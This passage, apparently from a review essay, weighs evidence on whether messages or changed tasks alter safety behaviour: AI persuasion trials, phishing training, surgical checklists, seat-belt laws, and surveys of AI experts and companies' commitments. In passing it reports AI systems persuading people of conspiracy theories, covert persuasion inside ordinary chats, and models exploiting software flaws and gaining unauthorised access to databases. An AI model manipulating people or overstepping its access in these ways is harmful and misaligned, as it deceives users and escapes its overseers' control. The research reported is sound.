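The same researchers' follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), suggests that the conversations work because of the evidence the AI presents. Most changes to the AI's instructions had little effect, but the conversations stopped working when the AI had to argue without facts. In another follow-up, *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Boissin and colleagues found that it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. These results count against the view that believers can't be persuaded by facts, and give some support to the deficit model, at least for people who get an answer to their specific concern.

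The method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

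Conversation may also have less of an advantage when the goal is to get people to take a precaution. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal et al., 2025) reports a trial with 930 parents who were hesitant about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. Three minutes with a chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message. Reading official health material did at least as well, and its effect was still there after 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded after 15. Comparing a new method only with no message can therefore make it look better than it is.

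### A code of ethics and stories of harm

Professional bodies often try to influence practitioners through a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make ethical decisions in 11 short scenarios. Some participants first saw the code and an instruction to consider it. The researchers found no significant difference between their decisions and those of participants who had not seen the code.

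These conditions favoured the code, since people had it in front of them just before they decided, whereas at work they might not have opened it for years. The scenarios were hypothetical and the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it gives little reason to expect much from emailing the code to staff.

After watching data scientists skip the templates in their organisation's responsible AI process, Nahar and colleagues tried stories instead. They recruited 29 practitioners, screening out people who were very interested in responsible AI. Each participant looked for possible harms from a system they were working on, using two fairness goals from Microsoft's template. They worked on the first goal without help. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to read either two ordinary stories of harm or two designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. An AI system wrote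 all the stories, which were similar in length and about the participant's type of system.

In one of the surprising stories, an AI system schedules lift repairs. Only one employee, who is disabled, uses the building's accessible lift. The system learns that this lift is rarely used and keeps postponing its repairs, until it breaks down and traps him for hours.

| | Ordinary stories | Surprising stories |
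|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first goal, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second goal, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On the second goal, people who saw the surprising stories spent twice as long as those who saw the ordinary ones, an effect size of about 1.4, and named over four times as many new categories of harm. Nahar and colleagues also write of "10 times more" time, which their averages don't support. One participant first said of stereotyping, "I don't think this applies to this system", but added harms of that kind to his list after reading a story that reminded him of his wife's country.

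The five participants who already championed responsible AI did about the same with either kind of story. Those who benefited had thought there was nothing to look for, which supports the idea that a folk explanation of AI harm, and not just a lack of time, had hindered them.

The experiment was small, and participants spoke their thoughts aloud to a researcher, which may have made them more diligent than they would be working alone. They spent some of the extra time reading more stories, and one participant read five and took 31 minutes. Nobody checked whether the harms people named were likely or serious, and a vivid story could lead a team to focus on an unlikely harm and overlook a common one. The researchers found some of the stories too dramatic.

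Neither McNamara's experiment nor Nahar's measured a change to a real system, but Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 participants two months later to ask what they had done since, and nine replied. All six who had seen the surprising stories reported changes, such as stricter checks on data, while the three who had seen ordinary stories reported little. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified their answers.

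### Messages about AI risk

Reading about AI risk can change people's opinions within an hour, though perhaps not on the point the writer cares about most. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans articles about AI to read. Four groups read neutral explanations that either described AI in human terms, such as "thinking" or "deciding", or avoided such terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions.

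After reading articles warning of catastrophe, a fifth group of 97 people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, although this was closer to the articles' subject.

The researchers judged these changes by comparing the group's answers before and after reading, not by comparing the group with the others. The result on AI's effect on society is fairly convincing because people answered the same question twice in one session. The questions about safety testing changed between the two rounds, so people may have sounded less confident only because the second set was harder to be confident about.

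Several groups have tested which AI risks are best at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the highest- or lowest-ranked message would move people who saw nothing else. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one lowered the average for mental health.

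A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post arguing that campaigners should lead with more immediate harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which topic prompted them to sign.

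Extinction ranked last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so warning of extinction is probably a poor way to get signatures from the general public. Jobs ranked differently in the two tests, which suggests that the rest of the ranking depends on the country, the wording or the measure.

People may still take the risk of extinction seriously. The same post describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. People can evidently become more worried about a danger without seeing anything useful they could do about it.

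Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, to partly explain the weak response. The larger body of evidence on fear appeals gives this explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory, using 89 groups that had seen messages mentioning death, and found support for none of them. The average same-day effect of these messages was positive, but smaller than that of messages that didn't mention death (0.16 compared with 0.34).

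Abstractness may be a better explanation. In the tests behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was also the only hypothetical story, as the others came from news reports. So a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet can hold people's attention, though one story isn't enough to tell which of its features made it compelling.

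Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short articles on AI safety and became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

There is less evidence on who should deliver the message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy arguments attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or no one. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 92% of people who saw one believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people trusted labelled content less, so labels can affect other judgements. None of these labels named an organisation that people already distrusted, as the Cumbrian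 farmers distrusted the Ministry of Agriculture, so the results are little help in judging whether an agency's reputation matters.

Endorsement by many experts may help a little. In two experiments, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found that telling people that scientists agreed increased support for AI research, but only indirectly, by changing how much agreement people perceived and how hopeful they felt. Those messages promoted AI's benefits, so a message about its dangers might work differently.

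### How long the effects last

Most experiments on messages measure opinion within minutes of the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% at a public event at Harvard. The study had no control group, the attendees had chosen to come, and they had just spent the event thinking about the subject. Estimates changed least among those who already knew the most about it.

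King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which people did paid work under an algorithmic boss. Reading expert commentary on AI's benefits or risks changed their views on governments using AI, and the change was still there days later, even when the commentary contradicted their earlier beliefs. Whether the work went well or badly made no difference to those views.

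Most of the effect of persuasion can disappear within months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up of 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after an AI or a human had tried to change their minds. The AI's influence was still detectable, but only 14% of it remained, and the humans' influence was no longer detectable. In another experiment, an AI got people to give more real money to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on whether people gave again.

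The effects of Costello's conversations about conspiracy theories persisted better, but that follow-up came after only two months. It may also be easier to keep someone from returning to a belief whose evidence has been discredited than to sustain a new opinion that nothing in daily life reinforces.

Even the immediate effect may depend on the artificial setting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared two ways of using AI to change people's minds about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In a survey experiment with 1,406 people, one conversation openly about the subject moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations in the intended direction. The researchers then had a chatbot work arguments about basic income into people's ordinary conversations for eight weeks. This had little effect, although they had picked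 a topic that would come up naturally.

Participants in a survey experiment are paid to read the advice, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would otherwise notice and read it, which they must do before it can change what they do. Outside the experiment, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet is thinking about the spreadsheet, and a developer facing an approval request is thinking about the code.

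## Field trials and programmes: what changed practice

At work, people can close a page of safety advice unread, and employees of a Californian hospital system often did so within seconds.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Many employers train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake and gives tips for spotting the next one. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023.

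The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one fake email a month for eight months. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive quiz, and its advice was either general or about the email that had just fooled them. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The email's content mattered far more. Only 1.8% of people clicked on a fake Outlook password reset, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy.

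An attacker may need only one click. Suppose 20 people receive an email that fools 10% of untrained staff, and training cuts this to 8.3%. If each person acts independently, the chance that at least one clicks falls only from 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) to 82% (1 − 0.917²⁰).

The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and people completed the training on only 24% of all visits. Completion was no lower on repeat visits, so people had not simply grown tired of it.

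Another reason is that only people who clicked got any training. About 10% of staff had clicked after one month and 56% after eight. If 30% of the trained groups had seen a training page at a typical point in the trial, and the whole 1.7-point effect came from them, their click rate would have fallen by nearly six points. Training everyone would not necessarily work better. All staff also had to take an annual online security course, and Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked.

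People who completed an interactive quiz had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who opened one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something, or they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because people who completed a plain text page did no better afterwards. But answering a whole quiz takes more patience than clicking a button at the bottom of a page, so the people who completed quizzes may differ from those who completed text pages.

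Two other trials found little benefit from training. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and showed an optional training page to half of those who clicked on a phishing email. In the half with training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A later trial by Lain and other colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement. But people who received only an email warning of consequences for failing again did just as well, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the lesson.

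Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations would get more for their money from technical measures. For example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine website protects people who haven't noticed they are on a fake one.

### Why before-and-after figures flatter a programme

Phishing training looks much better in studies without an untrained comparison group. In one such study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies, who had to complete a short course whenever they fell for a fake email. The share of emails that fooled people fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to about 4.2% by the end of the year, and the researchers credit the training with a 52% reduction.

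Compulsory training may well work better than optional training, but this study can't show it. The emails varied from month to month, and individual ones fooled between none and 36% of their recipients. A few emails that were easier to spot towards the end of the year would look like progress. The lowest rate also came in August, when many staff were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another, and treat this as evidence of learning. Chance alone could produce a higher figure. Each person received about 10 emails, and 5.1% of all the emails succeeded. If everyone had a constant 5.1% chance of falling for each email and learned nothing, then

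share fooled exactly once = 10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹ ≈ 32%

share fooled at least once = 1 − 0.949¹⁰ ≈ 41%

So about 78% of those who fell for one email (32/41) would never have fallen for another.

Employers' records can also make training look harmful. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns at an American university. Employees who clicked on one fake email, and so saw the training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The estimate depends on their statistical model, because the university had no group that clicked and saw no training.

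Timing is another reason a programme can look more effective than it is. Suppose a hospital ward averages four infections a quarter, has eight in one bad quarter, and starts a safety programme in response. The next quarter will probably have about four even if the programme does nothing, so the programme will seem to have halved infections. A programme can also get credit for an improvement that was already under way, or for the effects of another measure that began in the same year.

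A randomly chosen control group has the same bad luck, background trends and emails as the group that gets the programme, so comparing the two removes the errors these cause. When nobody wants to be left out, organisers can instead introduce the programme to every ward in random order, and researchers can compare the wards that have started with those still waiting in the same month. The main weaknesses are that waiting wards may hear about the programme and change early, and that staff know when their own ward has started.

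### Roll bars for tractors

Overturning tractors are the leading cause of death on American farms. A roll bar protects the space around the driver from being crushed, and according to *An exploration of rollover protective structures (ROPS) rebate program media coverage*, a roll bar and seat belt together are 99% effective at preventing death and serious injury. Fitting a roll bar to an old tractor costs about $1,200 and takes much more effort than spending a minute reading a training page.

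Manufacturers have fitted roll bars to tractors as standard since 1985, but *Key factors for successful implementation* estimates that 40–50% of tractors on American farms lacked one, despite years of safety advice. The paper's explanation is that tractors last for decades, fitting a roll bar takes time and money, and many farmers don't feel they are personally at risk.

In 2006 New York State began a programme that made fitting a roll bar cheaper and easier. It combined publicity, a rebate, and a telephone hotline that helped farmers find the right kit for their tractor model. Such rebates typically cover about 70% of the cost, so a farmer would pay about $360 of the $1,200.

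A trial in New York and Pennsylvania in 2006 and 2007 tested rebates and publicity separately and together. One region got rebates, another publicity, a third both, and a fourth neither. Farmers' readiness and intention to fit a roll bar rose most in the region with both. This suggests that rebates work better when farmers hear about them and know why roll bars matter. But only one region got each treatment, so local differences could explain the result. Some farmers who intended to fit a roll bar also probably never did.

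Counting rebates would not settle the matter either, because some farmers would have bought a roll bar anyway. The 1985 change in manufacturing is more dependable, because every newer tractor comes with a roll bar whatever its owner thinks of the danger. Stronger boilers probably protected steamboat passengers in the same way. But farmers still decide on every trip whether to wear the seat belt, and a roll bar protects them less well without it.

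### The surgical safety checklist

Surgeons already knew to operate on the right patient and to give antibiotics in time, but the World Health Organization's surgical checklist changed how the team worked together. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The items include confirming the patient's identity, counting the sponges, and having everyone introduce themselves by name.

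In 2009 researchers reported that after eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, adopted a surgical safety checklist, the share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* gives these as reductions of 47% and 36%. The United Kingdom and Canada soon made checklists compulsory, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

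The 2009 study compared patients before and after the change, with no control group. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, across more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* gives this as a relative fall of 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from about a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving of deaths.

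Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve, since their death rate was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate with the checklist. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study from a Chilean hospital that found almost 30% lower odds of death, suggests that the checklist helps most where the standard of care is not yet high.

### Whether surgical teams really used it

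Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. But in an editorial published with the study, Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, argued that the checklist had probably failed there because teams were not really using it. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing, so the record can be complete even if the team never went through the checks.

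Studies from elsewhere make this plausible. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* cites a study in which teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of 11,151 operations. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* reports that the most common barrier in earlier research was resistance from individual team members, especially senior doctors. Hospital staff also greatly overestimate how often they clean their hands, so their reports about checklists may be unreliable too.

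But nobody watched the operations in Ontario, so Leape's explanation is only a guess. People could also give the same explanation whenever a checklist failed to reduce deaths, even if teams had used it properly. Comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with those whose teams did not wouldn't show whether Leape is right, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when more patients die anyway.

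Leape and the Ontario researchers were partly answering different questions. A surgeon wants to know whether going through the checklist properly helps patients. Ontario's figures are good evidence for a health minister, who wants to know what will happen if hospitals have to use the checklist, including some careless box-ticking.

The best evidence on whether the surgical checklist itself reduces harm comes from Norway, where Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced it to five surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. The trial covered only two hospitals, but a general improvement in surgery can't easily explain the result, because some specialties were already using the checklist while others had not yet started.

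Scotland's surgical death rate also fell faster once hospitals began introducing the checklist. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, the rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. There was no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, which may account for much of the improvement.

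### Catheter infections in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that enter the body along it can cause a deadly blood infection. In 2004 Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University began a programme in Michigan's intensive care units to get doctors to follow five existing recommendations. They were to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes and themselves with sterile clothing, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter at the groin where possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needed.

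The programme included much more than its famous checklist. Units put the equipment on a single cart so staff didn't have to search for it, and hospital executives made sure chlorhexidine was in stock. Nurses had authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, and teams discussed every day whether each catheter could come out. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, and staff regularly saw their unit's infection rates.

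In the 103 units that supplied data, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. It was still low after three years in the units that were still reporting. The programme had no control group, but in a later trial, Jill Marsteller and colleagues randomly chose which of 45 American units would adopt the approach first. The rate in the first group fell from 4.5 to 1.3 within months, while the rate in the waiting units fell from 2.7 to 2.2. Because the first group started with the higher rate, some of its larger fall may have been a temporarily high rate returning to normal, but the waiting units also improved further once they joined.

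Neither study shows which part mattered most. A hospital that used the checklist without the cart, the nurses' authority and the infection figures would be trying something quite different from what was studied. Papadimos, Hensely and colleagues (2008), in *Intensivist supervision of resident-placed central venous catheters*, describe an American unit that made full sterile precautions compulsory in 2003 but at first had no specialist supervising the doctors who inserted the catheters. They concluded that supervision was important for reinforcing the rule.

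### The English attempt to repeat it

England tried to reproduce these results between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter days to about 1.5.

But units joined the programme in stages, and infections were already falling in those still waiting to join. The fall did not speed up after staff received the training. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care also fell, which the programme could hardly have caused. Most of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* also notes that units differed substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, even if just as many patients have them.

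For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, researchers visited 19 English units, 17 of which took part in the programme. In 11 of those 17, the main or only change the programme made was to set up a system for collecting infection data. Staff in every unit the researchers observed, including the two outside the programme, already knew the recommended practices and widely used them.

The English result therefore shows that Michigan's methods add little where people already do most of what the guidance asks, not that the methods fail. An agency planning to copy a successful programme should first find out how many people still ignore the guidance.

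### Seat belts: campaigns, laws and policing

Seat belts are a good way to compare persuasion and enforcement because few people wore them when American campaigns began in the 1960s, which left plenty of room for use to rise.

Persuasion alone did little to increase seat belt use. The National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* describes a campaign in Oakland County, Michigan, that raised use among drivers from 18% to 21%. Later in the 1970s, a car industry group spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan, and use rose by four or five percentage points. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, evaluated a radio and television campaign using 22,000 vehicle observations and found little effect on belt use or attitudes. In a controlled experiment, researchers showed belt advertisements to households on only one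 of two television cables and found no significant difference in belt use between the two groups of drivers.

Laws had a much larger effect. According to Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection*, the Australian state of Victoria was the first place with many cars to make seat belt use compulsory, in December 1970. As other Australian states followed, use across the country rose from just over 20% to about 75%. In the United States, use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, while 31 states passed belt laws.

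These are also before-and-after figures, but they are hard to explain by causes other than the laws. Belt use in America had barely changed for years, then jumped by more than 30 percentage points on average in the states that passed laws. It had already jumped in Australia and several European countries after they passed theirs. Because these places introduced their laws at different times, the comparison works somewhat like a staggered trial, although nobody randomised the order.

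Seat belt laws seem to raise belt use more when they let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Some American states have such laws, while in others police can issue a ticket only after stopping the driver for something else. In 2024, 68% of the states and territories with the stronger kind of law had belt use of at least 90%, compared with 7% of the rest, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2024* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Places that pass strong laws may have more cautious drivers, but when states strengthened their laws in the 1990s, belt use soon rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

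Visible policing adds to the effect. In Elmira, New York, a well-publicised police campaign raised seat belt use from 49% to 77%. NHTSA cites a review of 15 studies in which short campaigns of this kind raised use by about 16 points. Use often fell by about six points afterwards, leaving a gain of roughly 10 points. Repeating the campaign every year seems to keep use from falling further.

Publicity mattered a great deal when it told drivers about extra patrols, because drivers who don't know about them have no reason to change. In a national campaign in May 2002, belt use rose by 8.6 percentage points in 10 states that advertised heavily, 2.7 points in four that advertised a little, and 0.5 points in four that bought no advertising. But advertising could not replace the patrols. NHTSA also reports a comparison of states with high and low belt use, in which the most important difference was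 the amount of enforcement, not media spending.

NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts front-seat belt use at 91.3%. The agency doubts that new campaigns would raise use as much as earlier ones did, because most of the people they could persuade already buckle up.

### The car that would not start

The US government also tried to make seat belts hard to avoid. It required 1974 cars to have an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. In one set of observations in six urban areas, 59% of drivers of these cars wore a belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light (Transportation Research Board, *Buckling Up*, 2004).

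The gain did not last. Many drivers disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and the public resented a car that would not move even a few feet without a fastened belt. In response, Congress banned the government in 1974 from requiring interlocks or even continuous buzzers, a milder measure. The replacement was a reminder lasting four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second version wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

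In an earlier test, drivers of rental cars used their belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with a buzzer and 23% with neither. But people rarely tamper with rental cars, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. The Transportation Research Board criticised the government for introducing the interlock without adequate field trials.

### Changing the task or changing the message

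Overall, changing the task or the consequences of ignoring the advice worked better than changing the message. Seat-belt laws with visible policing had the largest effects, and the Michigan programme and the Norwegian checklist trial also had large effects. Phishing training and seat-belt advertising, which only gave people information, rarely changed behaviour by more than five points.

Part of this contrast may come from differences in study quality. The phishing trials were randomised, while many of the best-known results for changing the task came from before-and-after comparisons, which tend to exaggerate effects. The Norwegian trial and the size of the belt-law effects suggest that changing the task does have an advantage, though probably a smaller one than the headline figures.

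Several cases go against the pattern. The interlock changed the task more completely than any other measure here, but it lasted about a year. Ontario's compulsory checklist may have changed what staff recorded more than how they performed surgery. A change in the task can fail if people can easily bypass it, or if it gets in their way when there is no danger. Users could likewise resist the automated check that Anthropic made the default in its coding agent if it blocks too much harmless work.

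Messages also helped as part of a larger programme. Advertising made belt patrols far more effective, and roll-bar rebates seemed to work best when farmers also heard why they needed a roll bar. The National Academies' history reports a common view that years of education about belts made it easier to pass the laws, though nobody has measured this.

| Measure | Design | Effect | Strength of evidence |
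|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training after a click | Randomised trial, 19,789 staff, eight months | 1.7 points fewer clicks | Strong, though from one organisation |
| Roll-bar rebates with publicity | Comparison of four regions | Largest rise in readiness and intention to fit one | Weak for roll bars actually fitted |
| Surgical checklist in eight hospitals | Before and after | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Weak for the size of the effect |
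| Compulsory checklist in Ontario | Before and after, 101 hospitals | Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, possibly by chance | Fairly strong evidence against a large effect |
| Checklist in Norway | Staggered start in random order, two hospitals | Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% | Fairly strong |
| Michigan catheter programme | Before and after in 103 units, then a randomised trial in 45 others | Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days in Michigan and stayed low for three years | Fairly strong for the whole programme, weak for any one part |
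| English repeat of Michigan | Staggered start | 60% fall, but no faster after training | Fairly strong evidence that the programme added little |
| Belt advertising alone | One controlled experiment, several before-and-after studies | Usually 0 to 5 points | Fairly strong |
| Belt laws | Before and after in many places | Often 30 points or more, with some slippage | Strong |
| Visible belt policing | Review of 15 studies | About 16 points, then a loss of about 6 | Strong, but for a time when fewer people wore belts |
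| Ignition interlock | Comparison of 1973 and 1974 cars | 59% belt use compared with 28%, fading as drivers disconnected it | Strong for the first effect |

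## Applying the findings to AI safety knowledge

In hospitals and on the roads, changing the task or its consequences usually affected behavior more than changing the message. Whether that also works for AI depends partly on the audience. AI researchers, companies and worried members of the public have different reasons for not following safety advice, and some have far more power to act on it than others.

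### What AI researchers know and what they dispute

In a 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew some technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Many barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people.

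Experts who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concluded that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The survey supports this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead people to study safety, rather than the other way round. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or at most ten people, but they could account for much of the gap on turning AI off. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of them (15%) agreed with the statement. If ten of the 26 were safety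 researchers who all disagreed, then four of the other 16 agreed, or 25%. The gap would then shrink from 26 points to 16.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning theory, so a vocabulary test may be a poor measure of how well someone understands the subject.

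Some respondents gave substantial reasons for their doubts. Several thought that current methods would never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% of the sample agreed that existing methods could produce it. If they can't, safety researchers may be studying the wrong kind of system. One respondent argued that language models have no motives of their own, and so presumably no reason to resist being switched off. Another objected to forecasts that simply extend a graph, since the same method would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Others thought the pressing danger was companies using AI unethically, or slow damage from fake news and growing inequality.

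The objection to extending graphs is valid, but it gives no reason to expect progress to stop at a safe level. Other objections now look weaker, such as one respondent's claim that language models lacked the reasoning ability to produce new knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has since made striking advances in mathematics and coding, and that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. These incidents don't show that models have motives of their own, but a model can break into a database without them, just by pursuing a task that somebody gave it.

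Surveyors could distinguish researchers who have neglected the argument for a risk from those who dispute it by asking them to explain the argument and say which step they reject. A short technical introduction might help those who can't explain it, while those who reject a step need evidence about that step and may turn out to be right. Much practical advice doesn't depend on settling the argument. For example, limiting what an AI agent can access is useful whether the danger is a scheming AI or an ordinary bug. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

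### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 specific actions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had taken them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

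A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence got no credit. This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but companies may have good reason to withhold security details that could help thieves. Other scores were too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound although their models produced neither.

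The audit also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies beforehand. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. None met the commitment closest to spreading safety knowledge, which was to support initiatives that help citizens understand the technology's nature, limits and effects.

Companies can also change a promise after making it. Many developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the main framework. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of its speed.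 The company dropped the doubling from the new version while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Readers often could not learn about such changes from the company's own account of the revision. These accounts did not clearly identify 64% of significant changes, and 30% were not mentioned even vaguely. They left out weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% compared with 52%).

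The 75% figure makes the trend look worse than it was, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as changes, about 48% of all changes were weakenings. Some of those may have been sensible corrections to outdated rules. The classification is also uncertain, because language models did much of it and nobody else independently repeated Zhu's work.

### Government frameworks on paper and in decisions

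The best-known American guidance for organisations that use AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from 2023 on how to govern, identify, measure and manage risks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, reports that companies have steadily increased their use of responsible AI policies and tools, and that practitioners increasingly build NIST's framework into their procedures.

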